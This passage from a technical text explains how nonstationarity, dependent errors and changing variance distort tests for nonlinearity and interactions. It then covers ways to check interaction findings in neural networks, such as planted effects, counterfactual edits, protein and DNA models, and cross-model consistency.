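
Weak stationarity restricts only means and covariances. The mean and variance must be finite and constant, and the covariance between y_t and y_(t+h) may depend on the gap h but not on t.

A strictly stationary series with a finite variance is also weakly stationary, but the converse is false. Suppose the values are independent and alternate between draws from a standard normal distribution and coin flips worth −1 or 1. Every value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the series is weakly stationary, but it is not strictly stationary because odd and even positions have different distributions. The two definitions are equivalent if all the joint distributions are normal, because means and covariances fully determine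 a normal distribution.

A random walk, y_t = y_(t−1) + ε_t, is not stationary in either sense because its variance grows with every step. An ARCH series can be stationary even though it alternates between calm and volatile periods, as long as the rule that produces those periods never changes.

### How change over time imitates curvature and interaction

Suppose y equals x in one period and 5x − 6 in the next, and x happens to be larger in the second period.

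| Period | Rule | x | y | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | y = x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | y = 5x − 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | y = 5x − 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

An analyst who pools the four points will find that y = x² fits perfectly, although the relation is linear in each period. With p equal to 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, the true rule is

y = x + p(4x − 6).

The term 4px is an interaction between x and time. Moving x from 2 to 3 adds 1 in the first period and 5 in the second, so the mixed difference is 4.

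The two explanations differ only where there are no data. At x = 3 in the first period, the true rule gives 3 and the curve gives 9. An analyst could distinguish them if the same values of x occurred in both periods.

Change over time can also look like an interaction between two inputs. Suppose hot weather raises electricity demand more each year because households are buying air conditioners, while the price of electricity rises steadily over the same years. In the pooled data, temperature has a larger effect when the price is high, so the product of temperature and price will probably be significant even if price doesn't change the effect of temperature. A network trained on these data may learn the interaction, which would then exist in the network but not in the process that generated the data.

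More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Granger (2008), in *Non-Linear Models*, uses a result he calls White's theorem to show that a linear model with time-varying coefficients can approximate any nonlinear model. Teräsvirta (2017), in *Sir Clive Granger’s contributions to nonlinear time series and econometrics*, gives the short derivation. If the previous value is not zero, define

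p_t = (expected value of y_t given the past) / y_(t−1).

Then y_t = p_t y_(t−1) + e_t, where the past does not help predict e_t. For example, if the expected next value is 0.5y²_(t−1), the coefficient p_t is 0.5y_(t−1). A fixed nonlinear rule and a linear rule with a changing coefficient can therefore describe the same series.

To choose between them, an analyst has to restrict how the coefficients may change. Koop and Potter (1998), in *Are apparent findings of nonlinearity due to structural instability*, compare three models:

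- a linear autoregression with fixed coefficients
- a threshold model, whose coefficients switch when a chosen lag crosses a threshold
- a linear autoregression whose coefficients drift in a random walk, so that past values of the series do not predict the changes.

With several lags, the threshold model contains interactions, because the value of one lag changes the effects of the others. Koop and Potter compare the models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under another, with each probability averaged over that model's possible parameter values.

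When Koop and Potter compared a drifting model, a threshold model and a fixed linear model on US inflation from 1947 to 1998, the drifting model received virtually all the probability and the threshold model about two parts in a billion. The threshold model beat the linear model by a factor of about 10, so an analyst who compared only those two could have taken the result as fairly strong evidence of nonlinearity. For UK industrial production from 1701 to 1992, the drifting model received 61 percent, the threshold model 37 percent and the linear model 2 percent. Without the drifting model, the threshold model would have received about 95 percent.

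Koop and Potter also simulated series of 200 values. When the coefficients drifted strongly, the comparison with a fixed linear model wrongly favoured the threshold model. Data from threshold models never favoured drift over the fixed linear model. They simulated only one series for each setting and call the results suggestive.

### What a surrogate-data rejection can mean

A comparison with phase-randomised surrogates tests the null hypothesis that a process is linear and stationary, with normally distributed values. *NeuMapper*, a method for analysing brain recordings, therefore treats the comparison as a test against any or all of these properties.

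The surrogates are stationary by construction even if the data are not. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls this the "nonstationarity trap". Consider a series of independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1 in the first half and 3 in the second. It has no autocorrelation, and randomising its phases spreads the large values evenly across the series. The squares of neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.16 in the original series, because large values cluster in the second half, but close to zero in the surrogates. With 1,000 values, the difference is about five standard errors, so a test based on squares would nearly always reject the null hypothesis.

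Adjusting the surrogates to contain exactly the original values would remove the difference in distribution, but the large values would still be in the wrong places.

Timmer (1998), in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, measured how much change it takes to produce a rejection. He started with a linear autoregression that oscillates with a period of about 10 steps, then made one of two changes that repeated every 250 steps:

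- He multiplied the series by a factor that rose and fell around 1. With a modulation depth of 0.3, the factor ranged from 0.7 to 1.3.
- He varied the period of the oscillation while keeping the variance constant. With a modulation of 15 percent, the period ranged from 8.5 to 11.5 steps.

Each series had 8,192 values and 50 surrogates. The test statistic was based on the correlation dimension, which depends on how the number of similar stretches in a series grows as the definition of "similar" loosens. For the unmodified series, the statistic stayed within 1.96 standard deviations of the surrogates' average, as it should at the 5 percent level. Amplitude modulation of 0.1 or 0.2 gave borderline results, while modulation of 0.3 or more led to a clear rejection, as did a 15 percent change in the period. Detecting either kind of change required comparing stretches long enough to capture the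 oscillation.

Timmer says both kinds of change are hardly visible in a plot, so inspecting a series by eye is not enough. He also used surrogates adjusted for the distribution of the amplitude-modulated series, so a non-normal distribution does not explain those rejections. He reports distances from the surrogates rather than rejection rates because the calculation was too slow to repeat a thousand times. He repeated the analysis on other simulated series and found no qualitative differences.

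Nonstationarity can also make rejections rarer. In *Surrogate data for non-stationary signals*, Schmitz and Schreiber simulated a linear series whose autoregressive coefficient rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and passed its values through a fixed curve, a transformation the null hypothesis allows. They ran 1,000 tests with nine surrogates each and rejected when the original series was easier to predict than all nine. A valid test would reject 10 percent of the time, but theirs rejected only 2.3 percent.

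In 35 percent of the tests, the original series was harder to predict than every surrogate, because its autocorrelations drifted while the surrogates' stayed constant. A two-sided test would have rejected 37 percent of the time instead of the intended 20 percent. The same drift can make a test reject too rarely or too often, depending on the statistic and the direction of the test.

The problem also affects newer statistics. De Domenico and Latora (2010), in *Fast detection of nonlinearity and nonstationarity in short and noisy time series*, fit a linear autoregression and measure the kurtosis of its residuals, which is high when extreme values are common. At a 1 percent significance level, their test rejected nearly 100 percent of noise-free series that were nonlinear or nonstationary. For a nonstationary linear model, the rejection rate stayed above 70 percent even with added noise 1.5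 times as large as the series' own variation. They designed the test to detect both properties, so a rejection does not show which one is present.

### Surrogates and tests that allow some nonstationarity

Schmitz and Schreiber let the surrogates change over time too. They cut the series into segments, make a surrogate of each segment, and join the surrogates in the original order. For a 2,000-value series whose oscillation period varied slowly, segments of about 1,000 values brought the false-positive rate to the intended 10 percent, except when the variation was strong. Segments of 250 values were too short for the drifting series, because the surrogates lost the correlations across the joins and became harder to predict than the original. They warn that no general theory guarantees a correct result and that the method does not suit series with sudden jumps or spikes.

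*Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes another adaptation for series with trends, the small-shuffle surrogate, which is based on a method that shuffles the values of a series. Moving the values only short distances preserves a slow trend.

An analyst can also test for changing coefficients before testing for nonlinearity. Ding and Zhou (2021), in *Auto-regressive approximations to non-stationary time series, with inference and applications*, prove that a linear autoregression with time-varying coefficients can approximate a wide class of nonstationary and nonlinear series. Their main condition is short-range dependence, meaning that covariances must shrink faster than 1/r as the gap r between observations grows. They then use a bootstrap to test whether the coefficients are constant, assuming that any change is smooth. Changes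 in variance alone do not affect the test, because they change the autoregression's errors and not its coefficients.

The nonlinear part of a series can change even when the coefficients of this linear approximation stay constant. For independent, zero-mean shocks ε_t, the series y_t = ε_t + cε_(t−1)ε_(t−2) has no autocorrelation for any value of c. If c changes sign halfway through the series, the interaction between the shocks reverses but the linear coefficients stay at zero.

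Gao, King and colleagues (2009), in *Specification testing in nonlinear and nonstationary time series autoregression*, make one kind of nonstationarity the null hypothesis. Their model is

y_t = g(y_(t−1)) + u_t,

where g can have any shape. Under the null hypothesis, g(y) = y, so the series is a random walk. Under the alternative, the series is stationary. Instead of assuming that the series is stationary in both cases, they assume that the errors u_t are independent and identically distributed, with a symmetric density and a finite fourth moment.

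The test multiplies residuals from pairs of times at which the series had similar previous values, then adds up the products. If the residuals still depend on the previous value, those in a pair tend to have the same sign and the sum is large. A random walk returns to the same values less often than a stationary series, so quadrupling its length gives about 8 times as many useful pairs, compared with 16 times for a stationary series. Gao and colleagues prove that the standardised sum is still approximately normal, and they use simulated random walks to set the threshold in smaller samples.

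The table compares their test with the Dickey–Fuller test, the standard linear test for a random walk, both at the 5 percent significance level. The pull is the fraction of the previous value that the linear part of the model removes at each step.

| Alternative | Values | Pull | Rejections, Gao and colleagues | Rejections, Dickey–Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 250 | 0.05 | 46.4% | 71.8% |
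| Nonlinear | 250 | 0.05 | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Nonlinear | 250 | 0.10 | 64.7% | 12.7% |
| Nonlinear | 750 | 0.05 | 69.4% | 12.1% |

The advantage on nonlinear series may be smaller in practice. Gao and colleagues chose how close values must be to count as "similar" by maximising power against the alternative they were simulating. Their Dickey–Fuller test also has no constant term, although the simulated nonlinear series settles around −0.57 instead of 0.

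A stationary linear series also violates the null hypothesis (first row), so a rejection is not evidence of nonlinearity. The model has only one lag, so it cannot contain an interaction between lags. Gao and colleagues leave the extension to several lags for future work.

### Errors that depend on each other

Even when a series is stationary, neighbouring errors may be related. For n errors with variance σ², the variance of their mean is approximately

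(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …),

where ρ_k is the correlation between errors k steps apart. In an AR(1) error, each error equals ρ times the previous one plus an independent shock, so ρ_k = ρᵏ and the bracket adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With a coefficient of 0.9, this factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. A mean over 1,000 positions is then as precise as a mean over about 53 independent positions (1,000/19). The last column of the table shows how often a nominal 5 percent test gives a false positive when it treats the errors as independent.

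| AR(1) coefficient | Variance factor | Equivalent independent positions in 1,000 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 65% |

Suppose the average mixed difference over 1,000 positions in a long text is 0.2 logits, with a standard deviation of 2. If the positions are independent, the standard error is 0.063 and the p-value is 0.002. If the mixed differences follow an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9, the standard error is 0.28 and the p-value is 0.47.

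In an autoregression, dependent errors can also bias the coefficients. Suppose y_t = 0.5y_(t−1) + u_t, where u_t is itself an AR(1) error with a coefficient of 0.5. A one-lag least-squares fit will approach a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the previous value of y contains part of the current error. A larger standard error does not correct this, but adding a second lag does, because the series is exactly a two-lag autoregression with independent errors.

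Changing variance can also make an interaction estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose an analyst estimates the interaction between two hot days from observed demand. Each of the three combinations with at least one mild day has 100 cases and a standard deviation of 1, but the combination of two hot days has only ten cases and a standard deviation of 5. The true standard error of the mixed difference is √(3 × 1/100 + 25/10) = 1.59. Assuming equal variances would give about 0.47, less than a third of the correct value.

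ARCH errors create a similar problem for tests that add squares and products of lags, because large lagged values are followed by large errors. Teräsvirta notes that in 2009 Becker and Hurn extended one of these tests to allow for such errors.

With heavy tails, a single observation can determine an average. If 999 mixed differences are 0 and one is 200, the average is 0.2. The sign count described earlier avoids this, but it measures how often the differences are positive or negative, not their average size, and it does not remove dependence between positions. Tests that use squares of lags also need finite fourth moments, and tests that use cubes need finite sixth moments, which some financial series may not have.

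### Robust standard errors, blocks and whole documents

Heteroscedasticity-robust standard errors allow each observation to have its own error variance. They would correct the calculation for hot days, but ten noisy cases give only a rough estimate of the variance. They still require the errors of different observations to be uncorrelated.

Newey–West standard errors allow for autocorrelation by adding the estimated covariances between nearby errors, with less weight on larger gaps. The analyst must choose the largest gap to include, and one common rule of thumb gives six steps for 1,000 observations. With an AR(1) coefficient of 0.9, the resulting estimate would be only about 29 percent of the true variance of the mean.

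The block bootstrap has the same difficulty. It cuts the series into blocks of consecutive observations, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into a new series of the original length. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies. The method preserves dependence within blocks but loses it between them. The table gives the average share of the true variance that the bootstrap captures for the same 1,000 positions.

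| Block length | Number of blocks | Share of variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 38% |
| 50 | 20 | 81% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |

Longer blocks reduce the bias, but ten blocks are too few to estimate the variance precisely. If a test involves lags, the analyst should also resample each value together with its own lags, because otherwise the joins between blocks would pair values that never followed one another.

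No block length is adequate if the correlations fade too slowly. In a long-memory series, the sum 1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + … keeps growing as the series gets longer. The linear models that Besher and colleagues fitted to exchange rates are an extreme case, because their estimated memory parameters imply that the correlation is barely lower at a gap of several years than at one month. Blocks also fail if the series has a trend, because resampling would move late values to the beginning and early ones to the end.

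For a collection of texts, the analyst can resample whole documents. This preserves all dependence within a document, including any effect of position, and requires no block length, but the documents must be independent of each other. Suppose 200 documents have 100 measured positions each, and any two positions in the same document have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what it would be if all positions were independent, so the 20,000 positions carry about as much information as 3,400 independent ones.

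Resampling documents is unreliable when there are only a handful of them, or when a few very long ones supply most of the positions. It also understates the uncertainty if several documents are near copies, come from the same author or report the same event, so the analyst should then resample whole groups of related documents. A single long sensor record has no separate documents, so blocks are the only units available to resample.

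### Experiments and observations

A frozen network computes the same function every time, so an analyst who sets its inputs does not need stationary data. Suppose a network receives both x and the period from the two-period example, where the four observed points could not distinguish the true rule from x². The analyst can run the network with x = 2 and x = 3 in each period and compute the mixed difference from the four outputs. It is 4 if the network has learned the true rule and 0 if it has learned x² and ignores the period.

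This requires every run to start from the same state. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, so the analyst must reset it between runs. The same applies to any stored context in a language model.

Extending a result beyond the inputs tested requires the measured quantity to be stable. For example, an average mixed difference over the first 500 positions of a set of texts describes those positions, and applying it to the next 500 assumes that the average is the same there. The texts don't have to be stationary in every respect, since their vocabulary or variance can change without affecting this average.

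| Claim | What has to be stable |
|---|---|
| The inputs interact in this network at these values | Only the network |
| They interact on average in texts like those sampled | The population of texts |
| They interact equally strongly at later positions | The average mixed difference across positions |
| They interact in the process that produced an observed series | The relation between inputs and outcome over all the pooled times |

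Setting the inputs at random can also reduce the damage from dependent errors. If an input and the error are independent AR(1) series with coefficients φ and ρ, the variance of the input's estimated slope is about (1 + φρ)/(1 − φρ) times what it would be with independent errors, or 9.5 times when both coefficients are 0.9. If the analyst draws the input independently at every position, φ is 0 and the factor is 1, however strongly the errors are correlated. This calculation assumes that an input affects the output only at its own position. In a language model, masking one word affects all the later outputs, so the analyst should use separate runs.

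### Position and context length

The effects of a transformer's inputs can change along a text even though its parameters are fixed. Suppose an attention head gives one relevant token a score of 5 and all the others a score of 0. The relevant token receives an attention weight of 0.60 when there are 100 other tokens, but only 0.13 when there are 1,000. If a later hidden unit responds only when the head's contribution is large, an interaction that depends on this unit may be present in a short text and absent in a long one.

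An analyst who only observes ordinary text may confuse the effects of position with those of the words. If negations tend to occur late in reviews, for example, their apparent effect will include part of the effect of position.

To separate the two, the analyst can place the same sentence after 0, 500 and 2,000 words of unrelated text and measure the mixed difference of "not" and "bad" each time. If the mixed difference changes, the interaction between the two words depends on context length, and a single average would apply only to the mix of lengths in the sample. Repeating the measurement with several unrelated texts would show whether the length or the content of the added text causes the change.

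### Overlapping forecast windows

Suppose that every hour, a network forecasts a sensor reading 24 hours ahead. Consecutive forecasts cover periods that overlap by 23 hours, so any unexpected event in those hours affects both errors. If the series is a random walk and the forecasts are as good as possible, errors k hours apart have a correlation of 1 − k/24, for k up to 24. The variance factor is then 24, so a year of 8,760 hourly errors carries as much information as 365 independent ones.

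This dependence can make a perfect forecaster look deficient. The BDS test would reject independence for these errors even though both the process and the forecasts are linear. The analyst can instead test one-hour forecasts, whose errors are independent here, or keep only every 24th error.

Two week-long input windows that start one hour apart share 167 of their 168 hourly readings. If the analyst assigns windows to the training and test sets at random, nearly identical windows will appear in both, and an interaction that the network has memorised may seem to improve its forecasts on new data. Splitting the series by date, with a gap long enough to prevent overlap between the two sets, avoids this.

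### Errors fed back during generation

When a network generates a sequence using its own earlier outputs as inputs, its errors can be nonstationary even if the series is stationary and the network never changes. Suppose the true series is y_t = 0.9y_(t−1) plus noise with a variance of 1, and the network's one-step forecast is always 0.1 above the expected value. If the network receives the real previous value at every step, its average error stays at 0.1. If it receives its own forecasts instead, the average error after k steps is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.65 after ten steps and approaches 1. The variance of the error also rises, from 1 at the first step to 4.6 at the tenth.

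Feedback also changes what an interaction measures. Suppose an analyst changes two words in a prompt, separately and together, and records the logits for the fiftieth generated token. If the network generates freely, the result is the total effect, which includes any effect the words have through the first 49 tokens. To measure the network's direct response, the analyst can supply the same 49 tokens in all four runs.

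Each complete generation counts as one observation, because each sampled token depends on those before it. Twenty independent generations of 500 tokens from the same prompt provide 20 independent observations, not 10,000.

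## Checking that a detected interaction is real

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for an interaction, but it does not rule out a mistake that affects every measurement in the same way. For example, if a network reacts oddly to mask tokens, a larger sample only makes the resulting false interaction more significant. Further checks can expose such mistakes, and it makes sense to run those that need only the method and the network before those that need outside data, other models or retraining.

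### Planted interactions and additive controls

Before trusting a method, an analyst can test it on a function whose interactions are known. For an additive control, the analyst can assign each of 100 words a random score and use the sum of the visible words' scores as the output. Adding 2 to the output whenever words 17 and 62 are both visible plants an interaction with a mixed difference of exactly 2 in every context.

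A method fails this check if it misses the planted pair, ranks that pair below pairs that do not interact, or finds interactions in the control. False interactions in the control may come from the output scale, since converting the sum to a probability would create them.

A real network is harder to analyse because it has many other interactions and may respond oddly to masks. The analyst can plant an interaction there too, without retraining, by adding 2 to the network's logit whenever both words are visible. The pair's Möbius coefficient should rise by 2 and its Fourier coefficient by 0.5. As a control, adding 2 whenever word 17 is visible should leave every interaction unchanged.

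Repeating this with smaller effects shows how small an interaction the method can detect. If it usually recovers an interaction of 2 logits but misses one of 0.2, then finding nothing is weak evidence against interactions of 0.2 logits. The analyst should also plant interactions among three or more words, including some without main effects, because boosted trees tend to miss those.

Methods that read weights need a different test, because the planted term is not in the weights. The analyst can train a small network on data that contain a known interaction, but the network may fail to learn it or may learn others. If the method misses the known interaction, the analyst can compute a few mixed differences directly to check whether the network learned it.

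Passing a test on planted effects is only a minimum requirement, because planted effects can be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied three tools that read a model's activations (its internal values). The tools had helped uncover behaviours that researchers implanted through extra training, but they did not help predict what drives naturally occurring behaviours. Implanted behaviours often leave conspicuous traces, such as activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt.

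### Editing the text in a new way

If a method finds an interaction by masking words, the next step is to change the same words by other means, such as synonyms.

Kang and colleagues' SPEX study includes a case that was later checked this way. They gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it. In the altered version, the trolley is already heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to judge whether the statement that one should not pull the lever was true or false. The correct answer is "true", but they report that the model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time.

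The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values for the logit of "true". SPEX instead found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

Butler and colleagues then replaced the words with synonyms. Using "tram" or "streetcar" for "trolley" had little effect, but replacing all four reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

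| | "Pulling" and "lever" kept | "Pulling" and "lever" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "Trolley" kept | About 92% failures | Not reported |
| "Trolley" replaced | Little change | Near 0% |

This result confirms that the four words matter to the error and that the Shapley values were a poor guide to fixing it. It does not confirm the interaction, because the failure rate is missing for one of the four combinations of replaced and unreplaced groups. If L is the failure rate with only "pulling" and "lever" replaced, the mixed difference between the two groups of words is approximately 0 − 92 − L + 92 = −L. If L is close to zero, replacing those two words accounts for the whole improvement, and the groups do not interact on this scale. If L is close to 92, the groups are redundant, and either one is enough to cause the error.

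If the error simply required all four words, replacing "trolley" alone should have removed it, but it did not. The model may treat "tram" as nearly the same word, in which case swapping in the synonym is not equivalent to masking "trolley". Another useful control would be to replace four unrelated words, since any rewording might make a memorised puzzle harder for the model to recognise.

#### Counterfactual edits as a general test

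CHIVE, a system from Karvonen and colleagues, automates such experiments. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate model then judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function that returns random whole numbers. Given the arguments 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

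For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by at most 15. If the true rate is 50 percent both before and after an edit, chance alone produces a change of 50 points or more about 0.01 percent of the time with 30 responses per prompt, and about 4 percent of the time with ten. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses ten responses per prompt when generating training data with CHIVE, which takes less compute but makes a single edit weaker evidence.

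Karvonen and colleagues also filter out edits that change several things at once and unstable behaviours, such as a story's heroine being renamed from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. They count only measured outcomes as evidence, not the agent's written explanations, which may be incomplete or partly wrong.

If an edit changes the model's responses, something in the prompt matters, but testing for an interaction requires four versions of the prompt. The renaming experiment changed "max" and "min" together, so it cannot show whether they interact. The agent would also have to rename each one separately. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of the mixed difference could be as high as 18 percentage points. Lowering that maximum to 5 points would take 400 responses per version.

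Edits can also show when an explanation only lists relevant concepts. Karvonen and colleagues asked language models to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. Access to activation-reading tools did not improve the predictions for either of two target models or any of three families of predictor. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the effective edits. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. The study excluded methods that alter the input, so it does not test masking methods such as SPEX.

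### Comparing the result with outside knowledge

Sometimes an analyst knows which inputs ought to work together. In HotpotQA, for example, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three per question in the examples that Kang and colleagues used. For each method, they took the ten strongest interactions and averaged the share of sentences in each interaction that were labelled. If sentences 3, 17 and 40 are labelled, the interaction {3, 17} scores 1 and {17, 22} scores 0.5.

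SPEX scored higher than the third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf indices at every number of maskings tested. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found contained exactly the three labelled sentences. There are 341,376 possible triples, so this match is very unlikely to be luck, although Kang and colleagues chose which example to show.

The score measures whether a method selects relevant sentences, not whether those sentences interact, so a method that paired the sentences with the largest main effects could also score well. A low score is ambiguous because the model may have learned the answer in training and be able to answer without the labelled sentences. The analyst can check for this by removing those sentences and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

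#### Proteins and DNA

Proteins provide a stricter comparison because laboratory methods can determine their structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and folding can bring distant parts of the chain into contact. Amino acids in contact often have to be compatible, so they tend to change together during evolution.

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) looked for these contacts in ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, changes each position in turn to each of the 20 amino acids and records how the logits change at every position. For a protein of 100 amino acids, this takes 2,000 runs of the model and produces four million numbers, which the method reduces to one score for each pair of positions.

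For each protein, they took the highest-scoring long-range pairs, half as many as the protein had amino acids, and checked them against known structures. Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80 percent of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 67 percent for a linear model fitted to related proteins and 87 percent for a predictor trained on known contacts. Full substitutions also worked better than small numerical changes to the input, which is another reason to prefer finite differences to derivatives.

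In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to DNA. They substitute one nucleotide, or DNA letter, and measure the change in the log-odds of each letter at the other positions. Suppose a model gives the letter A at position 72 a probability of 0.9 when position 1 contains T, and 0.2 when it contains C. Replacing T with C changes the log-odds of A by −3.6, from 2.2 to −1.4. This change compares two letters at position 1 and two outcomes at position 72, A or not A, so it is a mixed difference in the log-probability of the sequence.

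The resulting scores identified the paired letters in 172 yeast transfer RNAs almost perfectly, and substitution worked better than masking or gradients. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also checked the scores at splice sites, which mark the two ends of a segment that the cell cuts out of RNA. True pairs of splice sites had higher scores than pairs of a true site and a similar-looking decoy, and higher scores than random pairs of positions the same distance apart. Without these controls, a high score might reflect only the distance between the positions or a familiar short sequence.

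A model can predict contacts correctly without having learned the physics that produces them. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 natural protein variants that lack part of a folded region. Three structure predictors, including one built on ESM-2, generally predicted almost the same shape for the remaining part as it has in the complete protein. That shape is implausible because it exposes water-repelling surfaces that the missing part would have covered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short sequences rather than folding physics.

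They also found that whether the model recovered a contact could depend sharply on context. In one protein, ESM-2 did not predict a contact between two segments when 13 amino acids on each side of them were visible, but recovered it completely with 14. Random masking would rarely leave such a long stretch visible, so an interaction search based on it could miss the contact.

The methods may not transfer easily to other sequences. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisy when applied to RNA language models. It also finds problems with memorisation in common tests of RNA structure prediction. If a test molecule closely resembles one in the training data, an accurate prediction may reflect memorisation rather than a general rule, so the test should use molecules unlike those in the training data.

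### Repeating the measurement across models and wordings

An interaction that appears in several independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared pairs of open language models, from BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, chose ten of its words as inputs, and analysed the score of one next token to which both models assigned a high probability. They counted an AND or OR interaction as shared if it involved the same words and had the same sign in both models.

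Each predicted token had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 that were not shared. The shared ones tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words. These counts use a definition of interaction that allows single words, so some of the shared "interactions" may be main effects.

Two models would share some interactions by chance. If each had 40 AND and 40 OR interactions drawn at random from the 1,023 possible sets of words, they would share about 1.6 with the same sign on average. Sharing 2 is therefore hardly more than chance, while sharing 22 is far more.

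Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the prediction score. The percentage can be this high despite the low counts because it uses net effects, in which positive and negative effects cancel. For example, if shared interactions add 3 to the score, and the others add 5 and subtract 4, the shared ones account for 3/(3 + 1) = 75 percent. Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling effects as noise-like, but real interactions in a network can also have opposite signs.

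An interaction can be real in a particular frozen network even if it does not recur in other models. Recurrence is not conclusive evidence that it is real, because the same masks may produce the same artifact in several models.

A finding about one model should also hold when the wording changes but the meaning does not. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They used five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, and compared the strongest interactions among the words of each question and its options.

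When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the interactions changed sign. Another 43 to 47 percent kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Only 3 to 7 percent were stable. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so a consistent answer does not mean the model reached it through the same interactions.

In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Interactions among few words were generally the most stable. Larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with worked examples also gave more stable results.

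Qin and colleagues attribute the instability of high-order interactions to how the models represent complex patterns. Some of the instability may come from errors accumulating in Möbius coefficients. If a new template changes the output of every masked run by an independent error of 0.05 logits, a second-order coefficient changes by about 0.1 and an eighth-order one by about 0.8. The same effect could help explain why Lou and colleagues found that shared interactions involve fewer words.

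An analyst can measure an interaction under several templates and paraphrases before reporting it. If the mixed difference of "not" and "bad" is between 3 and 4 logits every time, the result does not depend on one wording. If the mixed difference changes sign, a claim about the interaction applies only to the prompts tested.

### Testing whether the model needs the interaction

An interaction can be real and stable but unnecessary for accuracy. Restricted retraining, which Sorokina and colleagues used in 2008, tests whether an interaction is useful by comparing a model that can use it with one that cannot. If the restricted model's predictions on new data are clearly worse, the interaction is useful.

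An analyst can build a model with no interaction between x₁ and x₂ by training two networks together and adding their outputs. One network does not receive x₁ and the other does not receive x₂, so the sum meets the formal definition of no interaction. For "not" and "bad" in reviews, the analyst would mask every "not" in one network's input and every "bad" in the other's, and add the two networks' logits.

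The comparison model should also consist of two networks of the same size, but without the restriction, so that a difference in capacity doesn't affect the result. The analyst should train both versions several times and measure accuracy on the relevant examples as well as overall. If "not bad" appears in 1 percent of reviews, losing the interaction can reduce overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Retraining is practical for a few pairs in a small forecasting network, but not for a large language model.

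Di Cecco tested whether interactions in general were needed by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is a weight λ times the average squared four-corner statistic, which measures how much each input interacts with the others. The table shows results for a network with one hidden layer, trained on the California house prices mentioned earlier.

| Penalty weight λ | Average squared four-corner statistic | Squared error on test data |
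|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

The smallest penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the squared error by only 0.008. The remaining interactions were more useful for prediction, since reducing the average interaction from 0.073 to 0.001 raised the error by a further 0.045. Di Cecco concludes that nearly additive functions can make almost the same predictions as the original network, and that nothing in ordinary training favors them.

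If the inputs were independent, an average of 0.855 would mean that interactions contributed a variance of at least 0.21 to the network's output. Removing most of this variance hardly reduced accuracy, and one likely reason is that the swaps used to compute the statistic can create unrealistic houses. The test data contain no such houses, so the network's behaviour on them does not affect its test accuracy.

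Correlated inputs also let a network replace an interaction with main effects, or the reverse. For example, a network may learn a product of neighbouring temperatures even though an additive function would predict just as well.

A network can also exaggerate an interaction. Suppose its output is g + h, where g is additive and h is the interaction, and the true outcome is g + ch plus unrelated noise. Subtracting h from the output changes the average squared error by

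(2c − 1) × the average of h².

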